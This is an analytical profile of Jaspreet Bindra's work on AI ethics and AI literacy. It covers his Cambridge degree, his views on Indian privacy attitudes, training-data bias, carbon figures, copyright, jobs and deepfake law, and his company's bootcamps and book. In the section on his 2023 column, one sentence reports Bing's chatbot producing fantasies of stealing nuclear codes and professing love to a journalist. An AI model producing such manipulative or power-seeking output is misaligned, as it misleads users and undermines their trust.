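# Jaspreet Bindra's work on AI ethics and AI literacy since his Cambridge degree

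## Bindra's career, his Cambridge degree and his study of privacy in India

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian technology executive, columnist and author who took a master's degree in AI ethics at the University of Cambridge after more than two decades in business. He trained as a chemical engineer at Gujarat University and finished an MBA in 1994, according to SpeakerHub's *Jaspreet Bindra*. Issuu's *Profile* (2023), a one-page biography, dates his corporate career from 1994 to 2017. In those years he worked for the Tata Group, was briefly on the founding team of Baazee.com, the online marketplace that became eBay India, served as a regional director at Microsoft, and led digital transformation at the Mahindra Group, a conglomerate. In 2019 he published *The Tech Whisperer*, a guide to AI and other new technologies for business leaders, which shares its name with his consultancy. He then took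 the Cambridge degree and later co-founded AI&Beyond, a company that teaches AI literacy.

A course on AI ethics covers the harm a system may do, who may suffer it and who should answer for it, while a course on AI literacy teaches people to work with the technology. How much Bindra's later work reflects his Cambridge studies therefore depends on what he studied, what he has argued since and what his company teaches.

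Bias, in this field, means a systematic tilt in a system's outputs for or against some group, often learned from the training data. *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*, the student newspaper Varsity's report on the new course, gave the example of an algorithm that downgraded women when ranking job applicants. Fairness requires that a system not treat people or groups differently without justification, but different measures of it can conflict. An employer may want software to shortlist men and women at equal rates, or to be equally accurate about both, and where the two pools of applicants differ, meeting one standard can mean missing the other. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a system's decisions and put right the harm they do.

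Bindra uses "AI literacy" to mean a general grasp of how to work with AI that carries over from one tool to another. In Ranjan and Bindra's *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (2026), a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India, he contrasted it with training, which shows someone where to find a menu in one product. He said that a person who is literate in English doesn't need training for each new novel.

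### The Cambridge course

The Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society is a two-year, part-time degree for working people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, developed it and teaches it with the university's continuing-education arm. Hughes Hall's *Ahead of the learning curve* reported in January 2022 that the organisers had meant to admit 25 students to the first intake but took 44. The students came from business, policy, technology, law and communications, and some had built AI systems but had not written an essay in decades. Hughes Hall, which hosted the residential weeks, stressed that the course was "not a technical degree".

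The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Master of Studies* lists the course's subjects as privacy, surveillance, justice, fairness, algorithmic bias, misinformation and responsible innovation. It presents them as workplace questions, such as how to foresee the damage a new technology may do or how to judge a system before buying it. The University of Cambridge's outline for the first intake divides the course into four taught modules and a dissertation. The first module covered the history and technical foundations of AI. The second covered privacy, fairness, safety, accountability and human dignity, and compared "different global perspectives" on them. The third taught methods from philosophy, history, literary studies and the social sciences, and the fourth covered law, policy, codes of ethics and activism. Four essays made up half of the final mark and a 15,000-word dissertation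 the other half. Teaching was online apart from four residential weeks in Cambridge.

Two of the teachers, Ganesh and Nyrup (2022), described their approach in *Cultural Work in ‘AI Ethics and Society’ Pedagogy* while the first students were still on the course. They wrote that they did not aim to "train AI ethicists" or to refine techniques for removing bias from algorithms, and that they encouraged students to stay ambivalent about both ideas. They argued that software reflects the history and politics of the society that produced it, so fixing the code alone does not remove the source of the problem. They described "AI ethics" as companies practise it as largely business ethics and a means to advance AI with minimal oversight. They also contrasted their two-year degree with executive courses of a few days or weeks, which they called the "drive thru" approach.

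Ganesh and Nyrup also noticed that students were acting as translators between the university and their employers. The students shared their essays with colleagues, started reading groups and gave talks. One student at a leading British retail bank wrote about algorithmic nudges, the small prompts software uses to steer customers, and then raised the issue with the bank's data protection team. Bindra's later work explaining AI to executives looks similar, but that doesn't show which ideas, if any, he brought from Cambridge.

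### When he studied, and what survives

Bindra almost certainly belonged to the first intake, whose course ran from 27 September 2021 to 30 June 2023. On 23 February 2023, the broadcaster NDTV published his column on the harms of generative AI, *With ChatGPT, The Ethical Time Bomb Is Ticking*, with an author's note saying he was "currently pursuing" the degree. The Issuu biography, headed 28 June 2023, says he had completed it. The next intake started in October 2022 and could not have finished the two-year course by then. Since the biography's date is two days before the official end of the course, "completed" may mean that he had handed in his work and was waiting to graduate.

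The title and text of his dissertation, and his essays from the course, do not appear to be public. He told Ranjan that he had looked "a lot into the cultural part, especially vis-à-vis privacy", but did not say whether he did so in the dissertation or in an essay. The subject would have suited either the second module, which paired privacy with global perspectives, or a dissertation on a topic of his choice.

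One public event connects Bindra with the subject while he was a student. On 27 April 2023 he and Subhashis Banerjee, a professor at Ashoka University near Delhi, moderated a panel called *The Ethics of Digitization in India* (2023). The speakers were Malavika Raghavan and Shirin Madon, who work on information systems at the London School of Economics, and Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation, who studies how to make algorithms transparent. The panel was part of *Many Worlds of AI*, a three-day conference on intercultural approaches to AI ethics held at Jesus College, Cambridge, by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Bindra's teachers were running the conference, and Ashoka co-organised the panel, according to the University of Bonn's *Many Worlds of AI* programme. Outstanding Speakers Bureau's *Jaspreet Bindra* records that he had been visiting faculty at Ashoka since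 late 2022. The conference website lists the participants but gives no written account of the discussion, so the panel is evidence of his interest but not of his views. Mint's *In conversation with Jaspreet Bindra*, an undated episode of a technology podcast, lists "being a student at the end of career" among its topics, but his answer is only in the recording.

### Indian optimism and the case of privacy

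Bindra's conclusions about privacy amount to a few sentences in the Carnegie India interview of May 2026, and its AI-generated transcript may contain errors. He said surveys repeatedly rank India at or near the top of the world for optimism about AI, with Europe, Australia and the United States near the bottom. He added that the same surveys, or similar ones, show Indians to be the least concerned about AI ethics: "they don't care in many ways". He attributed this partly to economics and partly to culture, and he had studied the cultural part at Cambridge.

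He concluded that caring less about ethics had "perversely" helped two of India's large state projects succeed. These were digital public infrastructure, the country's shared systems for identity, payments and data, and direct benefit transfer, by which the government pays subsidies and welfare straight into people's bank accounts. He thought other countries would find such schemes very difficult. The scale is unusual. *Problematizing Privacy and Surveillance from the Streets of Delhi*, a seminar paper (Rattan, 2025), reports that more than 1.3 billion people have enrolled in Aadhaar, the biometric identity system India introduced in 2009, and that over half a billion bank accounts have been opened under a government programme that began in 2014.

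Bindra did not name the survey, so it is unclear what the respondents were asked. This matters because a person who reports little concern about AI ethics may have weighed the risks and accepted them, may trust the government to deal with them, or may never have heard of them. IAPP's *Researchers publish study of Indian privacy perceptions* (2012) describes the largest Indian study of privacy attitudes of its time, in which two researchers in Delhi combined interviews and focus groups with a survey of 10,427 people. Bindra cannot have meant this study, because it was done a decade before ChatGPT and asked only about privacy in India, not about attitudes to AI across countries.

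Other remarks in the same interview cast some doubt on the claim. Bindra guessed that more than 80 per cent of people in India do not know that AI tools exist. If he is roughly right, a survey about AI ethics can capture the views of only a minority, and the lack of answers from the rest does not show indifference. He also said that the biggest barrier to using AI among educated people and company staff is fear, including fear about "their data going out into the void". Indians could still worry less about privacy than Europeans do, but people who avoid a product because of what may happen to their data do care about privacy.

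The causal claim is weaker still. Early in the conversation, Bindra offered familiarity with digital public infrastructure as one reason Indians are optimistic about AI, along with a young population and having less to lose than the West. Later, he offered low concern about ethics as a reason the infrastructure succeeded. The influence may run both ways, but recent surveys about AI do not measure what people thought about a biometric identity card in 2009.

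### Is privacy a Western or an elite concern?

The cultural part of the explanation is an older Indian argument. A column in Mint, the business newspaper for which Bindra also writes, said that private life is little understood in a country where family, community and village take part in almost everything. A girl may own a mobile phone, for example, but her family or even the community decides how she can use it. The example shows that the girl has little privacy, but nobody has asked her whether she would like more.

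Rattan traces a related argument, about class, to the government's defence of Aadhaar before the Supreme Court, where the Attorney General, K.K. Venugopal, said that "an elite few" could not invoke their bodily integrity against a scheme that served millions of poor households. The government's Economic Survey of 2018–19 likewise warned against imposing "the elite's preference of privacy on the poor". Bindra's economic explanation resembles this argument, but he was describing why people worry less about privacy, and did not say that they have a weaker claim to protection.

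The Supreme Court rejected the government's position in 2017. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar in 2012 as a violation of privacy. The word "privacy" does not appear in the Indian constitution, and rulings from 1954 and 1963 had declined to recognise a fundamental right to it. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* nine judges held unanimously that privacy is "intrinsic to the right to life and personal liberty". They rejected trading privacy for welfare, reasoning that people need civil liberties to check whether programmes for the poor work. They also compared the law of Britain, the United States, South Africa and Canada, and concluded that the values behind privacy are universal. In 2018 the Court upheld the Aadhaar Act but struck down some provisions, including one that let private companies demand Aadhaar before providing a service.

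The judgment is only a limited reply to Bindra. It establishes what the state owes its citizens, and the nine judges can be right about that even if most citizens give it no thought. The legal scholar Usha Ramanathan, whom Rattan quotes, drew this distinction explicitly: "I have a right whether I like it or not". The litigation does count against any suggestion that India accepted the system without opposition, since former judges, technologists, lawyers and development economists were among those who went to court.

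Scholars have also challenged the factual claim. Arora (2018), in *Decolonizing Privacy Studies*, warned against using cultural generalisations to explain how people in poorer countries treat their data, and proposed studying the history of what they actually do. *Debunking the myth that Indians are not private*, published by the legal news site Bar and Bench, suggests that the idea may have started in lobbying circles during the 15 or so years when India was trying to pass a data protection law, and gained respectability through repetition. This is conjecture, and the idea could be true even if it began that way. Ashoka University's *Privacy* more usefully points out that people often mistake privacy for secrecy, when it also concerns who controls information and how much power that gives them. Someone who tells their neighbours everything may still object to how a company or ministry uses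 their data.

Rattan's fieldwork comes closest to a test of Bindra's view. She spent several years among street vendors in Delhi, chiefly in the Sarojini Nagar market, and found much that supports him. The vendors enrolled in Aadhaar eagerly and rarely minded the state knowing about them. This had little to do with indifference. They collect every identity document they can because each one gives them a claim on the state. Most lack a secure legal right to their pitch, and they pay weekly bribes and run from inspectors several times a day. When a Delhi court gave some of them temporary permission to trade in 2011, the main proof it accepted was a ticket for an earlier eviction. Vendors told Rattan that officials then stopped writing names on the tickets. Several welcomed digital payments because a visible trail might end the bribes.

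They also feared being seen by the wrong officials. One vendor defended the state's need for information, but began by granting that "privacy is important". Rattan concludes that neither side of the national debate describes them well. She calls it "facile" to reject privacy as Western or elite, but finds that the lawyers' picture of an individual guarding personal data does not fit people who share phones and documents with relatives and neighbours.

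The vendors signed up because an identity number brought rations, proof of address and some hope of protection. These benefits are another possible explanation for the success that Bindra attributes to a lack of concern about privacy, since people who cared a great deal about it might have enrolled just as fast. However, findings from a few markets in one city cannot be generalised to 1.4 billion people.

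## What Bindra has argued about bias, copyright, jobs and deepfakes

Bindra's most detailed published criticism of AI appeared in his NDTV column in February 2023, while he was still a student. He named four harms of generative AI: its energy use, plagiarism, the loss of creative jobs and, "most worryingly", bias. He did not list deepfakes. He doubted that the companies' safeguards would hold, and pointed to the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced fantasies of stealing nuclear codes and declarations of love for the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose. He also complained that online payments and digital health records had exposed people's private lives, though by 2026 he was praising India's public digital systems.

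He has continued to discuss ethics since then. In his Mint column *The ethics of AI will prove more important than the technology*, Bindra (2025) treated ethics and literacy as a single theme and warned against letting AI slip out of human control. In November 2025 AI Spectrum India, a trade publication, reported a keynote in which he called broadly for transparency, safety, the prevention of misuse and regulation that balances innovation with accountability. His emphasis on the particular harms he listed in 2023 has changed a good deal.

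### Bias in the training data

Bindra began his argument about bias with the people who write the online text that models learn from. His examples were Reddit, where he wrote that 67 per cent of American users are men, and Wikipedia, where he wrote that women make up less than 15 per cent of contributors. Both figures appear in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a paper that he described elsewhere in the column as influential. The Reddit figure came from a 2016 survey.

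A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. If most sentences about engineers in that text use "he", the model will give "he" a higher probability after the word "engineer", even though no one programmed that prejudice into it. Reddit influenced GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, largely through its links. OpenAI built part of GPT-3's training text from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and used such pages as examples of good writing when it filtered a much larger crawl of the web. Those users, who were mostly male, therefore helped decide what text the model was trained on.

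The gender shares are only indirect evidence, however, because they show who wrote or selected the text but not how it describes women. Bindra cited no direct test, such as a comparison of a model's answers about men and women, or of its treatment of job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

His figures also leave out many sources of bias in India. In Google's *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, the researcher Nithya Sambasivan said that Indian data may come mostly from middle-class men because they are more likely to be online. More than half the population, mainly women and people in rural and tribal communities, lacked internet access at the time, and caste and religion can add further biases. She rejected the assumption that developers can fix this by collecting more data, since people who are offline produce little of it.

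Bias has remained a public issue in India. The Sunday Guardian's *The left hand of AI* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit that an app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. Bindra did not bring up biased training data in his later interviews with The Hans India, the Free Press Journal or Carnegie India. Carnegie's interviewer asked him only about deepfakes and copyright in the discussion of ethics, which partly explains the omission there. He came closest in March 2025, in *Grok is a chatbot that does what Musk often likes to do* (Bindra, 2025), which discussed the outrageous answers of Elon Musk's chatbot. He gave technical reasons for them but added that Grok was "designed to be like its owner". This kind of skew comes from a company's choices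 about its product and would remain even if the training text were perfectly balanced.

### The 125 flights to Beijing

Bindra's NDTV column gives a striking but incorrect figure for the carbon emissions from training AI. He wrote that training a generative model with 213 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) "just once" can emit as much carbon dioxide as 125 round trips between New York and Beijing. He added that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which could lead readers to imagine a far larger total.

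The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum (2019). They estimated that training one 213-million-parameter translation model emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 87 kilograms. Their separate figure for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of designs to find a better one, was 626,155 pounds, or about 284 tonnes. Payal Dhar (2020), in *The carbon impact of artificial intelligence*, rounded the larger figure to 300,000 kilograms, wrongly attributed it to training a single model and compared it to the 125 flights. Bindra's column repeats the mistake. Dhar's figures imply about 2.4 tonnes per passenger for each round trip, so training the translation model once emitted roughly 4 per cent of that amount.

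Even the figure for the search was too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, David Patterson and colleagues (2021), who had access to Google's records, recalculated it as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that the search tested full-size models, when it had mostly used small stand-ins, and that it ran on ordinary hardware in an average data centre. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google, which had an interest in a low number, but one of them, David So, had run the search and knew what it involved.

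The correction weakens Bindra's example more than his general point. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 once emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which at Dhar's rate is about 230 passenger round trips. Bindra's figure of 125 flights to Beijing would therefore have been an underestimate for GPT-3. Bindra also cited a forecast in The Guardian that data centres could use as much electricity as Japan by 2030, and the International Energy Agency made a similar projection in 2025.

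In 2023 Bindra tried to alarm his readers about AI's environmental damage, but his later commentary treated energy differently. In *From Capability to Judgment*, a Hans India interview looking back on 2025, he described the revival of nuclear power for data centres as one of AI's physical foundations and counted "energy abundance" among China's strengths. In the Ranjan and Bindra interview of May 2026, environmental damage appears as one of the fears that keep educated people from adopting AI.

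### Copyright

In 2023 Bindra wrote that generative models "plagiarise content", citing the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. He also asked who would own a Mona Lisa in the style of the Indian painter M.F. Husain: the user, the model, Husain or Leonardo.

The London case did not settle whether training on other people's pictures is lawful. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main copyright claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the images users generated. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy imported into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, though the judge later allowed Getty to appeal that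 ruling. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of the software that produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. The judgment therefore neither confirms nor refutes Bindra's charge of plagiarism, which is as much a moral complaint as a legal one.

By May 2026 he expected technology to "win", and said he did not know how anyone could stop it. He predicted that AI companies would share revenue with large content owners and that models would cite their sources more often. He called this a halfway solution that would please neither side but improve on the present one-sided arrangement. He also set out a defence of the companies that is not in the 2023 column. He said that all knowledge builds on earlier knowledge and that a doctoral thesis rests on a hundred papers, but that the difference is that the student cites them.

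Citation solves less than this suggests. The links a chatbot shows are usually pages it retrieved by searching the web. They do not identify which of the millions of works in its training data shaped the answer, and an illustrator whose style a model imitates may get no credit. Citations also don't pay anyone, especially if readers never click on them. In January 2025 Bindra had welcomed chat-based search as a release from the "tyranny" of Google's ten blue links. By the time of the Hans India interview, he was warning that search engines that answer questions directly would force the web to find a new economic model, or risk "killing the very creators AI depends on".

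Revenue sharing has a similar gap, because the deals he foresees are with "big content creators", and a freelance illustrator can't negotiate with an AI company the way a newspaper group can. In *Pay your muse*, also in Mint, Saha (2025) argued that AI companies owe artists royalties. NDTV's *Why Does Your AI 'Ghibli' Look So Terrible?*, written after users flooded the internet with imitations of the Japanese animation studio, asked why independent artists should accept a system designed to undercut and eventually replace them. The government could require payment. In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed giving AI companies an automatic licence to train on copyrighted work in return for royalties, which a central body would distribute. Smaller creators would then receive royalties too, but they would lose the right to refuse to have their work used for training.

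His prediction plausibly describes who has bargaining power, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be fair. It also fits poorly with his argument in *Being AI in the age of humans* (Bindra, 2025) that the real question was how AI would learn to thrive among people "on our terms".

### Jobs and the example of India's IT industry

Bindra's early remarks on jobs were about artists. In 2023 he wrote that a "generate" button could in theory replace illustrators, photographers and graphic designers, and that customers would shrug and use it if the results were cheap and good enough. Since then he has concentrated on office work and become more hopeful.

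Bindra's main argument about jobs is that technology has historically created more of them than it has eliminated. In *The Human Edge in an AI World*, Bindra (2025) recalled that Indian trade unionists once smashed computers for fear of losing their jobs. He wrote that the PC and the internet did destroy some jobs but created millions more and made India a "tech superpower". He accepted that AI would eliminate some jobs too. He repeated the argument in a Free Press Journal interview, *The Intention Was To Build A National Learning Ecosystem* (Kanchwala, 2026), but said that the transitions are disruptive and that education must move fast enough to help. Three months later he told Carnegie India that stenographers had disappeared while an entire IT industry had grown up, with better-paid and more fulfilling work.

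The analogy is weakest on IT jobs, where it matters most to India. Computers created the IT industry because companies needed people to write, test and maintain software, and Indian engineers did this well for much lower wages than Americans or Europeans. AI can now do a growing part of that work, and if it can do it more cheaply, the industry loses the wage advantage on which it grew. Bindra's own observations support this objection. He told The Hans India that AI tools were generating more than 40 per cent of new enterprise code, and told Ranjan that consulting faced an "almost existential" threat. Outlook Business' *Brains Beyond Bots* (2025), which carries no byline but shares whole sentences with his Reader's Digest article, concedes that AI differs from the technologies of the agricultural and industrial revolutions because it threatens white-collar knowledge work.

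New industries may still appear. Few people in the early 1980s could have described the work of an Indian software exporter, and Bindra can fairly reply that nobody should expect to name the jobs of 2045 today. But that is one fortunate precedent, and even then former stenographers did not generally become software engineers. It gives little reason to expect the gains to arrive in the same country as the losses, or in time for the people who lose out.

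Other Indian commentators worry about particular groups of workers. Kapoor and Saad warn of a possible crisis among mid-career professionals, and think it may most affect people with higher living standards and less flexibility to start again. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, lists a commentary headlined AI "won't kill work but entry-level jobs may get scarce". Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, carries a report that nearly 3 million Indian jobs are at risk. Mid-career programmers and new graduates can be left without work even if a country gains jobs overall.

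Bindra's answer is to protect workers rather than jobs, a principle he credited to "someone in Sweden, I think a minister or a union worker". That was Ylva Johansson, then Sweden's employment minister, who told the New York Times in 2017 that Sweden would protect workers, not jobs. She was speaking for a country with strong unions, generous unemployment benefits and employer-funded councils that help redundant staff find new work. Bindra's version relies mainly on AI literacy, which may help displaced workers use new tools but doesn't give them an income while they look for an employer who wants those skills. Kapoor and Saad come closer to the Swedish model. They call for stronger social protection and for retraining that comes with resources, guidance and realistic routes into another job.

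### Deepfakes and the law

Bindra calls for severe legislation only on deepfakes. In the Carnegie India interview, he called them a "known evil" that nobody defends and argued that India should pass "exemplary" rules against them instead of attempting a single law to cover everything about AI. He also wanted a public campaign like the ones against smoking and better detection tools, though he expects forgers to keep catching up with those tools.

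He was less alarmed about their political effect. He said many deepfakes had circulated before India's 2024 general election, but that several surveys afterwards found they had not really changed voters' minds. A few months earlier he had told The Hans India that deepfakes had emerged in 2025 as "a serious threat to democratic processes around the world". The two statements are very different in tone, but both can be true, since a threat may grow after an election in which it did little harm.

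Bindra did not name the surveys. The better-known evidence is about how common deepfakes were, not whether they persuaded anyone. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard (2024), in *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages collected from users in Uttar Pradesh before the election campaign, and found AI-generated content in about 1 per cent. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024, including India's. These findings make a large effect on the result unlikely, but they suggest that few voters came across deepfakes, whereas Bindra's explanation is that voters saw through them. His explanation would be hard to confirm with a survey, because people deceived by a fake do not know they have seen one.

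His confidence in human judgment also has little support. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 studies and found that people identified fakes correctly about 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. CyberPeace's *How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?* describes a video that fooled many viewers by placing the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body. Much of the harm has nothing to do with votes. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is false. Sebastian and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Combatting AI deepfakes to safeguard Indian cricketers’ image rights*, write about sportswomen whose likenesses others can exploit.

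Bindra said, cautioning that he is not a lawyer, that he believed India used the Copyright Act to punish deepfakes and that no exemplary regulation existed. His account of the law was out of date, and the claim about the Copyright Act was incomplete from the start. An LSE blog post had pointed out in 2020 that India had no explicit deepfake law but that sections 67 and 67A of the Information Technology Act punish the publication of sexual material. BananaIP's *Safeguarding Digital Identity in the age of Deepfakes* describes how courts have also protected people's likenesses through privacy law, moral rights under copyright law and "passing off", the rule against trading on someone else's reputation.

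The government had also acted three months before he spoke, amending the binding IT Rules in February 2026. It had first relied on advisories to online platforms, which, as The Wire's *India Needs a Law to Govern Generative AI* pointed out, lack the force of statutes or rules. Jain (2026), in *India's AI Moment*, explains that the rules now cover "synthetically generated information" and require prominent labels and embedded identifiers on such content. Platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order, down from 36. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

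Even so, Bindra is right that India lacks the severe, dedicated deepfake law he wants. The new rules bind platforms but do not make it a specific crime to create a deepfake of someone without consent. Katiyar, in *Pixelated Perjury*, finds that the IT Act, the criminal code and the data protection law all fail to define AI-generated media. Kashyap, in a law journal article, recommends making it a crime to create or distribute deepfakes without consent. CyberPeace discusses a bill from an individual member of parliament that would combine consent, penalties and public education, much as Bindra proposes. Indian bills without government backing almost never pass, however. Tougher penalties would still depend on finding the culprit. Policy Circle's *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short* argues that technical gaps also weaken the government's approach.

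Jain, a Supreme Court advocate, agrees with Bindra that India should avoid one monolithic AI law, but she proposes broader rules than he does. She would require developers to build watermarks into any system that generates realistic media. She would also require records and human oversight wherever AI helps decide who gets a loan, a job, welfare or medical care, so that the people affected can challenge the decision. Bindra's test for legislation is whether everyone already recognises an evil. A deepfake of an actress passes that test because millions of people can see what someone has done to her. A woman refused a loan because of a biased model may never learn why, and a law against deepfakes would not help her.

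## What his company and his book teach organisations

Bindra now teaches managers who decide whether to use AI for lending or hiring, among others. He launched AI&Beyond in September 2024 with Anuj Magazine, a technologist with 16 US patents who had worked at Walmart, Citrix and McAfee. According to *Introducing 'AI Beyond' Created to Spread AI Literacy Across Industries*, a company press release that The Week ran unedited, the name comes from *Beyond a Boundary*, C.L.R. James's book about cricket and society. James asked what people know of cricket if they know only cricket, and the founders ask the same about AI. They promised to explore AI's "ethical, philosophical, and societal implications". The release lists Bindra's posts at Mahindra and Microsoft but not his Cambridge degree.

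The company's main product is the Generative AI Bootcamp. Bindra and Magazine (2025), in *Winning with AI*, describe the bootcamps as hands-on workshops of three hours to a day, in which people try a range of AI tools and apply some to their own business problems. Marketers, teachers, lawyers, executives and students have attended.

The company adapts each session to the client. In the Ranjan and Bindra interview, Bindra said someone in human resources at a cement company would get a "totally different" bootcamp from a manager at a bank. Adapting the sessions could help with ethics as well as productivity, because the possible harms also vary by job, such as a personnel manager wrongly excluding an applicant or a banker wrongly refusing a loan. Bindra said participants learn to use the tools "the right way" and safely, but he gave no examples.

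### The Ethics Bootcamp

The press release also announced an Ethics Bootcamp and claimed that a focus on ethical deployment "sets AI&Beyond apart". It gave no syllabus, length or clients, and none appear to be public. In *AI for All*, a Hans India interview with both founders, Bindra was asked how the company differed from its competitors and pointed to practical work on real business problems, while Magazine pointed to the tailoring by industry. When asked about their key programmes, they named the Generative AI Bootcamp, workshops, webinars and executive briefings, but not the Ethics Bootcamp. The company may have run it privately, merged it into other sessions or dropped it.

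Bindra does not appear to have published a framework of his own on bias, fairness or accountability either. The nearest thing is a promise in the publicity for AI Unboxed, a three-day course for senior executives that AI&Beyond created with Ashoka University. AshokaX's *AI Unboxed Programme*, the page for prospective students, offers "the necessary frameworks for ethical AI deployment", without naming any, and a 100-day framework for using AI in a business. Ashoka University planned the first cohort for November 2024 and said the course placed "a strong emphasis on ethical AI".

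The course's listed teachers did include a specialist, Anna Nicolis, AI&Beyond's adviser on ethics and regulation. She holds the same Cambridge master's degree as Bindra and used to be a global compliance manager at TP ICAP, a financial broker, so her appointment is better evidence of a commitment to ethics than the slogans are. However, the course page doesn't specify what she would teach or for how much of the three days. Even if she taught all three days, the course would still fall within the "drive thru" model of ethics education that two of Bindra's Cambridge teachers criticised.

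### Literacy, training and the three laws

Bindra likens AI literacy to knowing the grammar of a language, and distinguishes it from training in one product. He pointed out that most people learned to use the internet without training. When Ranjan suggested that literacy was less about the tools, Bindra replied that people do need to understand the tools, but not just one of them.

He sums up the case for literacy in what he calls his three laws:

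1. Not everyone needs to be an AI expert, but everyone needs to be AI literate.
2. Literacy will come to mean reading, writing, arithmetic and the ability to use AI in everything one does.
3. Investments by companies, governments and schools in AI tools will not "land" unless people are AI literate.

In this recommendation, prediction and causal claim, literacy means the ability to use AI, and none of them covers AI's harms. Someone who can read a loan agreement can find the interest rate, but needs to know something about lending to tell whether the rate is fair. Similarly, a manager may be able to operate any AI product on the market without knowing how to tell whether it treats women worse than men.

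### Does a lack of literacy explain why AI projects fail?

Bindra supported his claim about investment by citing a "famous MIT NANDA study", which he said found that 95 per cent of generative AI startups do not scale. He said one big reason was that people "weren't literate enough". The study is *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that works on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

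The 95 per cent refers to organisations, not startups, and the word "startups" may be an error in the interview's transcript. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reports that companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI, yet 95 per cent of organisations saw no business return. It also reports that only 5 per cent of "integrated AI pilots", trials in which a company builds AI into its working processes, were producing millions of dollars in value. The rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss.

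The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They relied largely on what people told them rather than on company accounts, so the 95 per cent is a rough estimate. It also doesn't show that the technology is useless, though investors took it that way and sold technology shares. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out that their interpretation was "not exactly what the research said".

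The study put most of the blame on the software, saying that most generative AI systems do not remember feedback, adapt to a company's way of working or improve with use. It called this lack of learning the main barrier and explicitly ruled out a shortage of talent as the core problem. The diagnosis suited Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for the kind of agents that might fill the gap. Some press reports extended the "learning gap" to the people and organisations using the software, which is closer to Bindra's version.

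The study gives Bindra's explanation some support. Participants rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle to expanding AI projects. But employees can refuse a tool because they don't understand it or because they understand it well and think it is bad. Fortune (2025) reported in a separate article that the study also found workers at more than 90 per cent of companies using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval, while only 40 per cent of companies had paid for official subscriptions. Many employees had evidently taught themselves to use AI, even while their companies' own projects were failing. Bindra could fairly reply that employees who paste confidential data into personal accounts still have more to learn about using AI.

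In his own experience, AI adoption inside companies remains "abysmally low" more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. He says companies have made the tools available but can't make people use them. He considers fear the biggest barrier, and thinks the hype and the pace of change also overwhelm people. Many try only the free tools, find that they invent answers and lack features, and decline to pay for something better.

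Teaching can reduce fear, and people who know how to check an answer may put up with a few mistakes. Still, cost and unreliable output are partly problems with the products, and some of the fear is reasonable. An employee who worries about where customer data will go needs to know what data the company allows in each tool. Lessons in responsible use might therefore do more for adoption than another demonstration of what AI can do.

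### The five steps of *Winning with AI*

*Winning with AI* presents AI literacy as a course for individual readers. Chintan Girish Modi, reviewing it in the newspaper Business Standard, described it as written for beginners. The book distinguishes "direction sense", the ability to keep up with AI and see how it will change one's work, from "execution sense", the ability to get work done with it. Execution has five steps, each named with an acronym whose letters stand for skills.

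| Step | Level | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| READS | Foundational | Real-time language access; editing and enhancing content; advanced search and research; document summaries; using AI as a sparring partner |
| WRITES | Intermediate | Writing documents; reach, branding and marketing; images and video; tailored communication and presentations; email and messaging; speaking and collaborating with AI |
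| ADDS | Advanced | Automating core processes; decoding markets and competition; data-driven decisions; sentiment analysis |
| THINKS | Strategic | Thought leadership; human resources and the division of work between people and agents; innovation and brainstorming; new products; knowledge management and AI as a "second brain"; strategic planning |
| DOES | Agentic | Delegating to agents; orchestrating complex processes; executing and expediting; support and customer success |

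The order suits a beginner. A reader starts by asking AI to summarise a report, where a mistake is fairly easy to catch, and ends by letting agents act. The risk rises because a bad summary may mislead one reader, while an agent can send the wrong message to a thousand customers. Yet none of the 25 skills is named for checking a result, testing for bias or deciding who is responsible for a mistake.

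None of the ten numbered chapter titles mentions ethics either. In the introduction, the authors promise advice on "minimizing data leaks", and according to the blurb on the bookselling site AbeBooks, the book will help readers "Grasp the ethics of AI". The publisher's free sample ends with the introduction, so it does not show how far the later chapters do this. The authors are open about using AI to research, outline and draft the book. They tell readers which tools they used and where, and credit ChatGPT at the end of the introduction.

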